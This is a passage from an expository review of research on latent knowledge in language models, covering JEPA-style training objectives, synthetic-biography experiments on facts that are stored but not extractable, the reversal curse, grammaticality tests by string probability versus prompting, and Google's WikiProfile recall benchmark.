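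The hidden states changed a lot with the smoothing objectives. The average angle between successive steps fell from about 2.0 radians to below 1.5, and the average cosine similarity between hidden states rose from about 0.1 to at least 0.7.

Sengupta then used the variance formula above to make some of these objectives act only in directions that the unembedding reads. The changes in the hidden states disappeared, and accuracy was 1.2 to 2.5 points lower than with the original versions. This suggests that the original objectives had mostly rearranged the hidden states along weakly read directions, much like changing the third number in the toy model. Sengupta also trained all the model's parameters with an objective that acted directly on the output probabilities. Over five runs per dataset, accuracy went from 48.7% to 48.8% on TURK and from 88.4% to 88.9% on SYNTH, well within the variation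 between runs.

The audit did not test LLM-JEPA's own loss, which compares two separate texts, so it does not directly refute that method. But its baselines raise doubts about how much the method adds. Sengupta's Llama 3.2 1B scored 88.9% on SYNTH and 50.7% on TURK with no added objective, whereas Huang and colleagues reported 71.5% and 30.9% for the same model with the JEPA term. The two studies used different training set-ups, and Sengupta scored only the first 500 test questions, but the gap is large and consistent with the error counts from Pu and colleagues. Accepting answers that ran on after the correct pattern would have added only about 0.1 points to Sengupta's baseline, so there was almost no stopping problem left to fix. OLMo 2, which also started from a high baseline, gained only 0.4 points from LLM-JEPA.

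### Latent prediction on a larger scale

One small model learning to write search patterns is a narrow test, and the evidence from pretraining is more favourable. Zhang and colleagues added a JEPA-like term to the pretraining of models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The term trains the last hidden state at each position to predict the hidden state that one of the model's early layers computes for the next token. They chose early layers because these keep more detail about a word's meaning in context, such as whether "bank" refers to a river or to money. For their largest model, this added about 2% to the computation and raised scores by 5.7 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and by 4.3 points on CommonsenseQA. Representation training can evidently improve test scores when it is used from the start of training, but both tests are multiple-choice, so the gains do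 not show that the model recalls more when it has to answer without options.

Probes do not always favour the new representations either. In *Predict and Reconstruct*, Boukhari (2026) trained one small text encoder to fill in masked words, and another to both fill in masked words and predict representations. The combined training spread the representations out more evenly, but probes were worse at recovering which words a sentence contained. Probes for meaning did about equally well on both encoders. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, for example, they scored 67.6% with the combined training and 68.7% without it. Boukhari tested the representations directly, so the lack of a benefit cannot be explained by an output test missing it. But both encoders were trained only briefly, which may not have been long enough for a benefit to appear.

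Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, question whether predicting text and predicting representations are really opposites. They show that the next-token loss already has the form of a JEPA. If h is the hidden state, w_v is the unembedding row for token v, and y is the correct token, the loss is:

L = −h·w_y + log Σ_v exp(h·w_v)

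The part −h·w_y pulls the hidden state towards the row for the correct token, which serves as the target representation. The logarithm keeps the model from lowering its loss by raising every score. In the toy model, when the correct token is "yes", the two parts are −2 and 2.313, which add up to the usual loss, −log 0.731 = 0.313.

On this view, the trouble with next-token prediction is that it pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation, and these share the author's wording and style as well as the subject. Balestriero and LeCun expected better representations from pairs that share only the subject, such as "a dog runs on the beach" and "a puppy plays by the sea" as captions for one photograph. They measured quality by checking whether texts with similar representations in the text model describe images with similar representations in a separately trained image model. A JEPA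 trained on different descriptions of the same image needed 21.6 million samples to reach the agreement that next-token prediction reached with 900 million, about 42 times as many. With more training, a JEPA with 109 million parameters surpassed a language model with 72 billion on this measure.

The training objective seems to matter as well as the data. In a smaller experiment, training a next-token model on pairs of captions for the same image barely improved its agreement with the image model, from 0.042 to 0.043, while a JEPA trained on such pairs reached 0.062. However, these JEPAs cannot generate text. The measure also concerns how a model arranges texts relative to each other, so a language model could score poorly on it and still answer questions about dogs and beaches well.

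## Controlled training: facts that are stored but cannot be extracted

To test whether a model can learn a fact from one kind of text yet be unable to use it in another, researchers need to know everything in its training data, which is hardly possible for a model trained on the web. If such a model gives Abraham Lincoln's birthplace correctly, it may have learned the fact from a biography, or its training data may have included the same question with its answer. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on biographies of invented people.

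### 100,000 invented people

The researchers invented 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They picked the first five at random, and the place of work was the city of the employer's headquarters. A program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. The biography of Anya Briar Forger starts with her name and birth date, October 2, 1996. Later sentences use "she" instead, as in the fifth, "She had a professional role at Meta Platforms."

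The main experiment had three steps:

1. Pretrain a small model (124 million parameters) on the biographies and nothing else, going through them 540 times.
2. Fine-tune it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?"
3. Ask the same kinds of question about the other half, and count only exact answers as correct.

The model was trained on the biographies of the people in step 3, and step 2 trained it to answer questions, so it should not fail because a fact is missing or the format is unfamiliar.

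After pretraining, the model predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies with over 99% accuracy. After fine-tuning, it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half of the people. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, which account for 5.5 of the 9.7 points. Some of the rest may be guesswork, since answering "New York, NY" for everyone's place of work would be right 13.7% of the time. A model with 682 million parameters that was trained on each biography 1,350 times also failed. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged, helped only slightly, so the model had not simply forgotten the biographies during fine-tuning.

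These facts are encoded in a behavioural sense, because the model can complete them when given text like the text it learned them from. Variety in the pretraining text, which Allen-Zhu and Li call knowledge augmentation, made the model able to answer questions about them.

| What the model read about each person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One biography, same order of facts for everyone | 9.7% |
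| One biography, sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five differently worded biographies, same order | 41% |
| Five differently worded biographies, each in random order | 96.6% |

### Why the name does not lead to the fact

When the model predicts Anya's employer during training, the preceding text contains her name, birth date, birth city, university and major. There are 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 possible cities, so the date and city together single out more than 99% of the 100,000 people. Linking "Meta Platforms" to the date and city lowers the training loss as much as linking it to her name, but a question about her employer gives only her name.

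Birth dates are the exception because they are the first fact after the name in every fixed-order biography. This probably also explains why accuracy fell to 4.4% when each person had a single biography in random order, since the birth date no longer always came first. When each person has biographies in several orders, the employer sometimes comes right after the name and sometimes after other facts, so only the name predicts it every time.

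Allen-Zhu and Li tested this explanation by training linear classifiers, called probes, to predict each attribute from the pretrained model's last-layer hidden states as it read biographies. They probed at six points, each just before the text stated one of the attributes, and let the probes make a small adjustment to the model's input layer. In the model trained on fixed biographies, the employer probe's accuracy stayed near chance (1.5%) through the first four facts, then jumped to 99.5% just before the employer's name. In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probe's accuracy reached 99.9% before the model had read any of the facts.

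A second set of probes used only the person's full name as input. The probes' accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on questions across the training sets. When a probe could predict a person's attributes from the name, fine-tuning could teach the model to give those attributes in answers.

So whether a fact is decodable depends on the text the model is processing. For the model trained on fixed biographies, Anya's employer is decodable after four sentences about her but not from her name alone, and the model also fails to give her employer when asked. These experiments show that a model's parameters can store a fact that a question doesn't bring into its hidden states. They don't demonstrate hidden knowledge in the sense of the Volvo case, where a probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never wrote it.

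### Questions, celebrities and masked words

A model can learn to answer questions about people from one fixed biography each if it also sees questions about other people during pretraining. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half the people into pretraining, with four question entries for every biography, the model answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. It learned the answers to the training questions first, then the biographies of the same people, and later the remaining biographies and the answers to questions about them. Each question gives only a name and asks for an attribute, so the questions train the model to link the two directly. The model then seems to have stored the other biographies in the same way.

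Other people's biographies can have a similar effect. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five reworded and shuffled biographies, to a set of people with one biography each. They fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the other group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about that group had not changed. With more natural biographies written by a language model, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. However, the celebrities' biographies had to resemble the others, and adding general text from Wikipedia and books did not solve the problem.

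The effect also appears in models that don't read only from left to right. BERT, an older kind of language model, learns to fill in masked words using the text on both sides. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a similar model for twice as long as the others, and it answered questions about birth dates and majors well but did badly on the remaining attributes. If "Bellevue" is masked in "Bellevue, WA", the state next to it is a better clue than the person's name several sentences away, so the model learns to link the city to the state. The month, day and year of a birth date don't predict one another, so the name is the best clue.

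### The reversal curse

Rewording a fact does not help if every version states it in the same direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse* that a model fine-tuned on statements of the form "A is B" could not answer with A when asked about B. Large commercial models show a similar imbalance, naming a celebrity's parent far more often than they name the celebrity when given the parent.

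The main experiment used invented celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, the director of the film "A Journey Through Time". For 30 of them, every training sentence put the name before the description. For another 30, the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all in the same order. A third set gave facts in both orders, in case this taught the model that such statements are reversible.

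The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, named the right person from a description 96.7% of the time when the training text had put the description first, but never when the text had put the name first. For the people whose names came first, it could give the description from the name 50.0% of the time. This figure is lower than 96.7% partly because descriptions are harder to match exactly than names.

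In twelve runs across four model sizes, the average log-probability of the correct name never differed significantly from that of a random name from the training set. In one run of the largest model, the averages were −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for a random one. Drawing more samples would therefore not have helped. When the prompt contained the fact in one order, however, models could easily give it in the other, so they could make the inference.

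Berglund and colleagues suggest that the training loss explains this. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of..." makes the film more probable after her name, but does not train the model to predict her name from the film. The model might still confirm that she directed the film, as with the novelist born in Dublin, but both of the study's measures test recall, so they don't show whether it would.

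Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested the explanation by varying which words a model had to predict. They used several sets of facts, including Berglund and colleagues' facts about celebrities. During training the models saw many facts in both directions, but the test facts in only one. Gemma 3 4B stayed near 0% on reversed test facts after ordinary next-token training. A pretrained BERT model that learned by filling in masked words reached 86.4% on the celebrity facts. Gemma reached 45.0% when each training text began with a partly masked copy of itself. Both methods fell to 0% when the training never masked the name to be recalled.

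BERT's success here fits with the failure of the BERT-like model on biographies. Masking trains a model to link the description to the name only if the model has to use the description to recover the name. If there is an easier clue next to the masked word, the model can learn to use that clue instead.

Even the successful models did not seem to store one fact that works in both directions. Their hidden states for "A is B" and its reverse were far apart, and a linear probe could not reliably tell such pairs from certain pairs of different facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues take this as evidence of two separate entries, though they note that a linear probe could miss a more complicated connection. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) supplied the second entry directly by also training on reversed text with names kept intact, which greatly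 improved answers to reversed questions. They argue that even trillions of tokens of ordinary text do not remove the problem, because so many facts appear rarely.

### How the link to a name forms

These experiments mostly compare finished models. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tracks models during training on similar biographies, with new ones generated from templates throughout. It tests each person's attributes in wordings the model has not seen for that person, so repeating a memorised sentence is not enough.

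The models first learned how common each attribute value was overall, for example which cities came up most often. Their performance then stayed for a long time at the level that these frequencies alone allow. They began to link attributes to individual people only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

During the plateau, the models were learning which earlier words to use when predicting an answer. To recall a person's employer, a model has to combine the parts of the name, retrieve what it has stored about that person, and move the employer to the position where it will write the answer. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text, does the combining and moving. Until attention connects the answer to the name, an error in the predicted employer mostly changes how the model processes words other than the name.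 To test this, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model using attention patterns copied from one that had passed the plateau, and the new model had no plateau.

When some people appeared more often than others, the models left the plateau sooner and could then use the same attention patterns to learn about everyone else, which partly explains why including celebrities helps. Too much imbalance made the models overfit to the people who appeared most often. Training on a small group first and then on the whole population worked better than a fixed imbalance or an even mixture.

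As soon as the models could recall facts about people in the training data, they also became overconfident about people who weren't in it. Fine-tuning on new people then quickly damaged what the models knew about the old ones, while the attention patterns stayed stable. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have damaged the stored associations themselves, whereas training on the fixed biographies left the associations intact but the models unable to extract them.

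Zucchet and colleagues measured only recall. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) tracked both recall and recognition while fine-tuning eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 150 invented facts. One fact was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models read ten wordings of each fact but no questions. At each stage, the researchers tested recall by asking for the cure, and recognition by asking whether Hoibalbali or some wrong substance was the cure.

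All eight models learned to recognize facts before they could recall them. At some stages, recognition was well above chance while recall was still near zero, and the training loss did not show this gap. More training usually closed the gap, but in one of the smaller models it lasted to the end. When the models then trained on unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly. Complexity theory does not explain such a gap on simple facts, but here the amount of training is enough to produce one.

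Recognition can also mislead, however. When Davidson and colleagues replaced the answers in the training text with new ones, the models switched to writing the new answers but accepted both the old and the new as correct. A model may thus accept a statement partly because it has seen the two names together, even if the statement is no longer supposed to be true.

### How far the results reach

All the models trained on fixed biographies can write the facts. Given the opening of Anya's biography, they continue with her university and employer, so a generation test with the right prompt would find these facts. The experiments therefore test whether a model can use a fact in a new context.

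Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that such a fact may remain unextractable however much the model is fine-tuned, but Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, found a case where very little fine-tuning was needed. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small model already pretrained on ordinary text, to memorise 100 invented facts for each of five relations, such as who is whose mother. Each fact consisted of a name, a meaningless marker for the relation, and the answer. Given ordinary questions and phrasings, the model then produced 36% of the answers. One round of fine-tuning on half the facts, with a single wording, raised this to 76% on the other half. For facts about authors, fine-tuning on one example was enough to reach 76% with new wordings. Seven other models also improved.

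More memorisation made the later fine-tuning work better, so heavy repetition did not make the biographies inaccessible. The results more likely differ because Wu and colleagues' facts had only a name and a marker before the answer, so the model could not link the answer to anything else. Wu and colleagues also used far fewer facts, and models that already understood ordinary questions. That prior understanding probably isn't the whole explanation, since Allen-Zhu and Li report that another team confirmed their results on a pretrained Llama model with 7 billion parameters. Reversal remained difficult. Training on some reversed facts raised accuracy on the others only from 0 to 26%.

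The biographies may also exaggerate the problem, because few real facts appear hundreds of times in exactly the same words and never in any others. Well-known people resemble the celebrities, so facts about them should be easy to extract. The experiments are a better guide to a fact that appears in one obscure document, but a model may not have stored that fact. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with web text. A model with 410 million parameters memorised almost none of the biographical facts when the biographies made up 30% of the mixture, but about 80% of them when the share was 40%. When the share was 20%, a smaller model memorised almost nothing even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, which goes to whatever lowers the overall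 loss most. Larger models had lower thresholds, but when a web-trained model fails to answer an obscure question, there is still a serious possibility that it never stored the answer.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026), an open reproduction of the biography experiments, supports the basic result. It again used 100,000 people, with five reworded and shuffled biographies each, and gave every person a friend and an enemy. The models, with 124 to 774 million parameters, correctly answered at least 93% of questions about single facts, but only about 1% of questions like "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?" Adding such combined facts to the pretraining data raised accuracy to as much as 78% on new questions about the people in those combinations, but accuracy stayed at 1–2% for people who had appeared only in plain biographies.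 Varied wording lets a model answer direct questions about a fact, but evidently doesn't let it use the fact in every task that needs it.

The evidence from larger models and real documents is more mixed. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, continued the pretraining of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on 36 scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports that the models had not seen. Paraphrases helped only when each training step used a small batch of text, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed about their value. Rewriting the documents as textbook chapters, blog posts and question-and-answer pairs helped more than paraphrasing for the same amount of text. The smallest model gained little from these formats, and their advantage grew with model size.

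The gains were modest and depended on the test. In a set-up close to ordinary pretraining, a 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered 42.3% of multiple-choice questions about stated facts when trained only on the rewritten versions, compared with 37.5% when trained on the originals and paraphrases. But training on the rewritten versions made the model assign lower probability to the correct endings of sentences taken almost word for word from the documents, with an average log-probability of −11.99, compared with −10.33 after training on the originals and paraphrases.

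## Testing grammar by probability and by asking

When a model trained on web text cannot answer a question about an obscure fact, it may never have stored the fact. This problem is largely absent with grammar, at least in widely written languages. Models write long passages of grammatical English, so they must have learned something about rules such as subject-verb agreement. Researchers can then compare how well different tests detect that knowledge.

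### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one feature, which makes one of them ungrammatical, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher string probability. Testers usually add the logarithms of the token probabilities, which amounts to multiplying the probabilities. With invented numbers:

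| Token | "Every child has studied" | "Every child have studied" |
|---|---|---|
| Every | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| child | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| has / have | −2.5 | −6.5 |
| studied | −7.0 | −6.8 |
| Total | −19.5 | −23.3 |

The totals differ by 3.8, so the grammatical sentence is about 45 (e^3.8) times as probable. Length and word choice have little effect on the comparison because the two sentences are equally long and use nearly the same words.

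Testers can instead number the two sentences, ask the model which is better English, and compare the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2". Models often favour one position, so testers ask again with the order reversed. Suppose a model gives "1" a probability of 0.8 when the grammatical sentence comes first and 0.7 when it comes second. It picks "1" both times, so it is right once. Averaging the log ratios of the right reply to the wrong one gives ½[log(0.8/0.2) + log(0.3/0.7)] ≈ 0.27, a slight preference for the grammatical sentence.

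To answer whether a sentence is grammatical, a model has to know what "grammatical" means as well as know the grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, imagine a model whose training text never contained the word. It couldn't answer a question that used the word, even though it would know just as much about sentence structure.

### How far the two methods agree

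Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the methods on three Flan-T5 models, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. They used four tasks:

- predicting the last word of a sentence, such as "wings" after "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large"
- choosing the likelier of two last words, such as "arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"
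- judging whether a single sentence is good English
- choosing the better sentence of a minimal pair

For each task, Hu and Levy measured probabilities directly and also tried three prompts. The direct measurements nearly always did at least as well as the prompts. An exception was a small follow-up in Chinese, where GPT-3.5 chose the right sentence of a minimal pair about 80% of the time when asked, but only 60% by string probability. They suggest that a model built mainly for English may need some Chinese text before a Chinese sentence to score it accurately.

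They also correlated the strength of the model's preferences under the two methods. The correlation generally weakened as the task moved from word prediction to sentence judgments, and as more prompt text separated the sentence from the answer. The match was imperfect even in word prediction, where a model that followed the prompt perfectly would give identical results. After "The keys to the cabinet", for instance, such a model would give "are" the same probability whether it continued the text or answered a question about which word comes next.

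Hu and Levy conclude that failing a prompted test is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a grammatical rule. Their prompts included no solved examples, which they acknowledge might have improved the models' answers.

### Task demands

Psychologists have a similar problem with young children, who may fail a test because they don't understand the question. They call such obstacles task demands. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, whereas turning the same sum into a story adds a task demand because the child must also read.

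Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, predicted that auxiliary task demands would hurt weaker models most. They tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of them fine-tuned. For grammar and word prediction, they compared testing a model by the probabilities it assigns with testing it by asking questions. For two kinds of reasoning, they compared having the model choose between given answers with having it write its own. They measured most of the gaps between the easier and harder tests in log odds, so a model that scores 80% on the easier test and 60% on the harder one has a gap of log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.98.

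The gap tended to shrink as models got larger on all four tasks, but the trend was not statistically significant for one kind of reasoning and only just significant for grammar (p = 0.046). In two of the five model families, the grammar gap hardly changed, because even the larger models answered the question at about chance level. Hu and Frank also followed one model, OLMo 7B, through training. The probability it gave to the correct last word levelled off early when they measured it directly, but kept rising for longer when they asked the model for the word.

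An easier test can also overstate a model's ability. In one puzzle, the task is to find the price of a coat that is $10 cheaper than a chair, when buying both costs $13. The choice test compares only the correct answer, $1.50, with the tempting one, $3. On puzzles of this kind, small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the tempting one but much preferred other answers to either, so they had hardly solved the puzzles.

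### Do models report their own probabilities?

A model might correctly judge whether a sentence is grammatical without using whatever makes it write grammatically, for instance by applying rules it has read in textbooks. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested this on 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, using 1,048 minimal pairs and eight prompts.

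Both methods were accurate. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when tested by string probability, and larger ones did better when asked. But the methods often disagreed about which pairs a model got right. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only about 0.25. If each method were right on 90% of the pairs, for example, they would agree on 82% by chance, and a kappa of 0.25 would mean they agreed on only 86.5%.

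Some agreement is to be expected even without introspection, because good models have similar views about grammar. Song and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's judgments track its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model:

1. For each minimal pair, they computed every model's direct preference (the difference in log-probability) and its stated preference (the average over both orders, as above).
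2. They correlated the stated preferences of each model A with the direct preferences of each model B, including A itself.
3. They measured how similar A and B were by correlating their direct preferences. Some models differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.
4. They checked whether the correlation in step 2 was higher for a model paired with itself than this similarity would predict.

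On the 294 pairs where the models disagreed enough to be informative, a model's stated preferences tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked those of a nearly identical model, and no correlation exceeded 0.25. A second experiment on word prediction gave the same result, even with nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where there was no right answer for the models to agree on. Earlier studies that reported introspection had fine-tuned their models first, but Song and colleagues did not.

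They conclude that models' explicit judgments are separate from the knowledge they use to produce text. This conclusion assumes that string probability measures that knowledge. If a model also had an internal signal of grammaticality that only partly affected its probabilities, its answers could reflect that signal accurately and still score badly on this test.

### What else affects string probability

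Hu and colleagues give a simple account of what string probability measures. A writer first has a message m, and occasionally makes an error, with a small probability ε, when putting it into words. For a grammatical sentence s and an ungrammatical version s′ of it:

log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + constant

The two sentences in a minimal pair have nearly the same message, so the difference in their probabilities mostly reflects the error. In other comparisons, the message can matter more than the grammar. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons. In the invented example above, the ungrammatical "Every child have studied" scored −23.3, while a grammatical sentence about an unusual event, such as "Every ocelot has yawned", might score −35. Longer sentences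 also tend to score lower.

Hu and colleagues pooled the sentences of five English datasets and measured how often a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one. This happened at most 75% of the time, even after they corrected for length and word frequency, compared with about 80% on minimal pairs. Critics such as Evelina Leivada object that people can judge a sentence on its own, so if probability measured grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues reply that their account predicts that the two groups' scores will overlap, so the overlap does not show that models lack grammatical knowledge. Their reply seems right, but passing a minimal-pair test shows only that a model is sensitive to a rule, not that it can classify single sentences.

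Two studies suggest that hidden states contain more information about grammaticality than string probabilities do. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell ordinary English sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. The probe generally separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than string probability did, even in other languages. With Gemma 2 9B, it ranked a random grammatical Swedish sentence above a random ungrammatical one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for probability. The probe was worse than probability at telling plausible from implausible sentences when both were grammatical, so it was not just detecting likely sentences.

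Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, compared probability with a probe on minimal pairs in 25 models. Probability did better in small models, by up to 13 points, but the probe matched it in larger ones and did better by up to 7. They also trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that relying on probability would give the wrong answers. This lowered the probes' accuracy by at most 3.2 points in any model.

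String probability is a measure of output, so it can miss knowledge just as prompting can. Probes can decode grammaticality from a model's internal states, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information when it writes or answers questions about grammar.

Explicit judgment is also worth testing for its own sake, because people rely on it when they ask a model to correct an essay. Asking does not always do worse than measuring probabilities directly. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested inferences like the one from "some" to "not all" and found that prompts generally did better.

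### Recent models

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, repeated the comparison on about 121,000 minimal pairs in 101 languages. The table gives average accuracy for the largest model they tested in each family, after it was trained to be an assistant.

| Model | String probability | Asking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 79.2% | 57.3% | 21.9 |
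| TinyAya (3.35B) | 74.6% | 54.8% | 19.8 |
| Qwen 3 (30B) | 78.1% | 68.7% | 9.5 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 79.5% | 74.0% | 5.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 (35B) | 82.4% | 80.5% | 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 76.1% | 82.3% | −6.2 |

The gap is small in the newer models and reversed in Gemma 4. Before assistant training, Gemma 4 scored 85.6% by probability and 84.4% when asked. Both scores were lower after training, but the probability score fell much further, which reversed the gap. Most of the pairs it got right before training and wrong afterwards were ones where its preference had been relatively weak. Part of the drop may also come from the format, since Chen and Jumelet scored the assistant versions inside a chat template and the original versions on plain text.

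The gap also varies with how much web text a language has, which an average over 101 languages doesn't show. In the seven languages with the most web text, Gemma 3's gap shrank from 23 points in the smallest version to 4 in the largest. In languages with very little, the assistant models in the table scored only 61–66% even when tested by string probability. That is not far above chance, so they had little knowledge that prompting could fail to reveal.

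String probability also depended on context. Putting a short sentence such as "Dies ist ein Satz auf Deutsch" ("This is a sentence in German") before the test sentence raised the original models' average from 81.9% to 84.0%. Measuring the probability of a bare sentence therefore also tests more than grammar, since the model has to identify the language. All these results concern agreement between subjects and verbs or participles, and the models answered without writing out their reasoning first.

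### When the probabilities are hidden

A minimal-pair test needs the probabilities of words the tester chose, including words the model would hardly ever write, but many commercial interfaces return only the text the model generates. Song and colleagues tested only open models because most commercial ones did not provide the necessary probabilities. In 2023, OpenAI stopped providing the probabilities of arbitrary tokens for one of its GPT-3.5 models.

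Sampling is a poor substitute. With the invented numbers above, "Every child has studied" would appear about once in 290 million samples and "Every child have studied" about once in 13 billion. Sampling only the word after "Every child" would be practical, since "has" would appear 8% of the time and "have" about 0.15%. But in a chat interface, the model replies to "Every child" as a message instead of continuing the sentence.

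Researchers therefore mostly have to test closed models by asking them questions. Consistently correct answers show that a model can express its knowledge of a rule, but wrong answers may mean either that it doesn't know the rule or that it had trouble with the question. Results from the largest open models suggest that trouble with the question is becoming less common, but researchers can't check this directly in a model whose probabilities are hidden.

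## Recall and recognition of facts in large models

Calderon and colleagues at Google built a test that separates facts a model never stored from facts it stored but cannot recall when asked. The test needs only the model's written answers, so it also works on models whose probabilities are hidden. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each.

### One fact, ten questions

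One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. The Wikipedia article names Love and Money before Paterson, so the direct question gives the band and asks for Paterson, and the reverse question gives Paterson and asks for the band.

| Test | What the model sees | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The article up to "along with bassist" | Bobby Paterson |
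| Question in context | The same opening, then a question asking for the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct question (two wordings) | Only a question asking which bassist formed Love and Money with the three from Friends Again | Bobby Paterson |
| Reverse question (two wordings) | Only a question asking which band Paterson formed with them | Love and Money |
| Direct multiple choice (two wordings) | The direct question, with Bobby Paterson, James Grant, Neil Cunningham and Stuart Kerr as options | Bobby Paterson |
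| Reverse multiple choice (two wordings) | The reverse question, with Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue as options | Love and Money |

The model answers each question eight times at temperature 1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro marks the answers. The model passes a question if more than half of its answers are right, leaving out those too vague to mark. Calderon and colleagues then use two definitions:

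- A model has encoded a fact if it passes at least one of the two tests with context, answering without thinking (that is, without writing out intermediate reasoning first).
- A model knows a fact if it passes all four questions that come without context or options.

The second definition is deliberately stricter. Reproducing a fact in any context is evidence that the model stored it, whereas robust knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction. Under these definitions, a model that names Paterson every time but answers one reverse question with the wrong band has encoded the fact without knowing it.

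Each fact then falls under one of five profiles for a given model:

- Encoding failure: the model has not encoded the fact and does not know it.
- Recall failure: it has encoded the fact but does not know it, even with thinking.
- Direct recall: it has encoded the fact and knows it without thinking.
- Recall with thinking: it has encoded the fact but knows it only with thinking.
- Inference without encoding: it has not encoded the fact but knows it with thinking, perhaps by working it out from other facts.

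### Stored but not recalled

Calderon and colleagues profiled 13 models using about 4.5 million answers. The table shows the percentage of facts in each of the first four profiles for six of the models. The fifth profile never accounted for more than 1% of facts in these six.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |
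| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 65.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98% of the facts, and GPT-5 had encoded 95%. However, Gemini 3 Pro had encoded but could not directly recall 26% of all the facts, and for GPT-5 this share was 34%. Thinking before answering reduced these shares to 11% and 12%. Across all the models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly.

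Calderon and colleagues conclude from the Gemma models that larger models store more facts but do not necessarily recall them better. Their results can also be read more favourably, since Gemma 3 1B directly recalled only about 6% of the facts it had encoded, while Gemma 3 27B recalled 47%. The larger model has more recall failures in total because it has encoded many more facts.

Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from how the two are defined. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each question, with or without context, and its results were independent. It would pass at least one of two questions for 99% of facts, but all four questions for only 66%. Real results on the same fact are not fully independent, so this exaggerates the effect. But GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it had encoded, and all four questions for only 65%. About half of its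 gap therefore comes from also requiring it to answer in reverse.

### Rare facts and reverse questions

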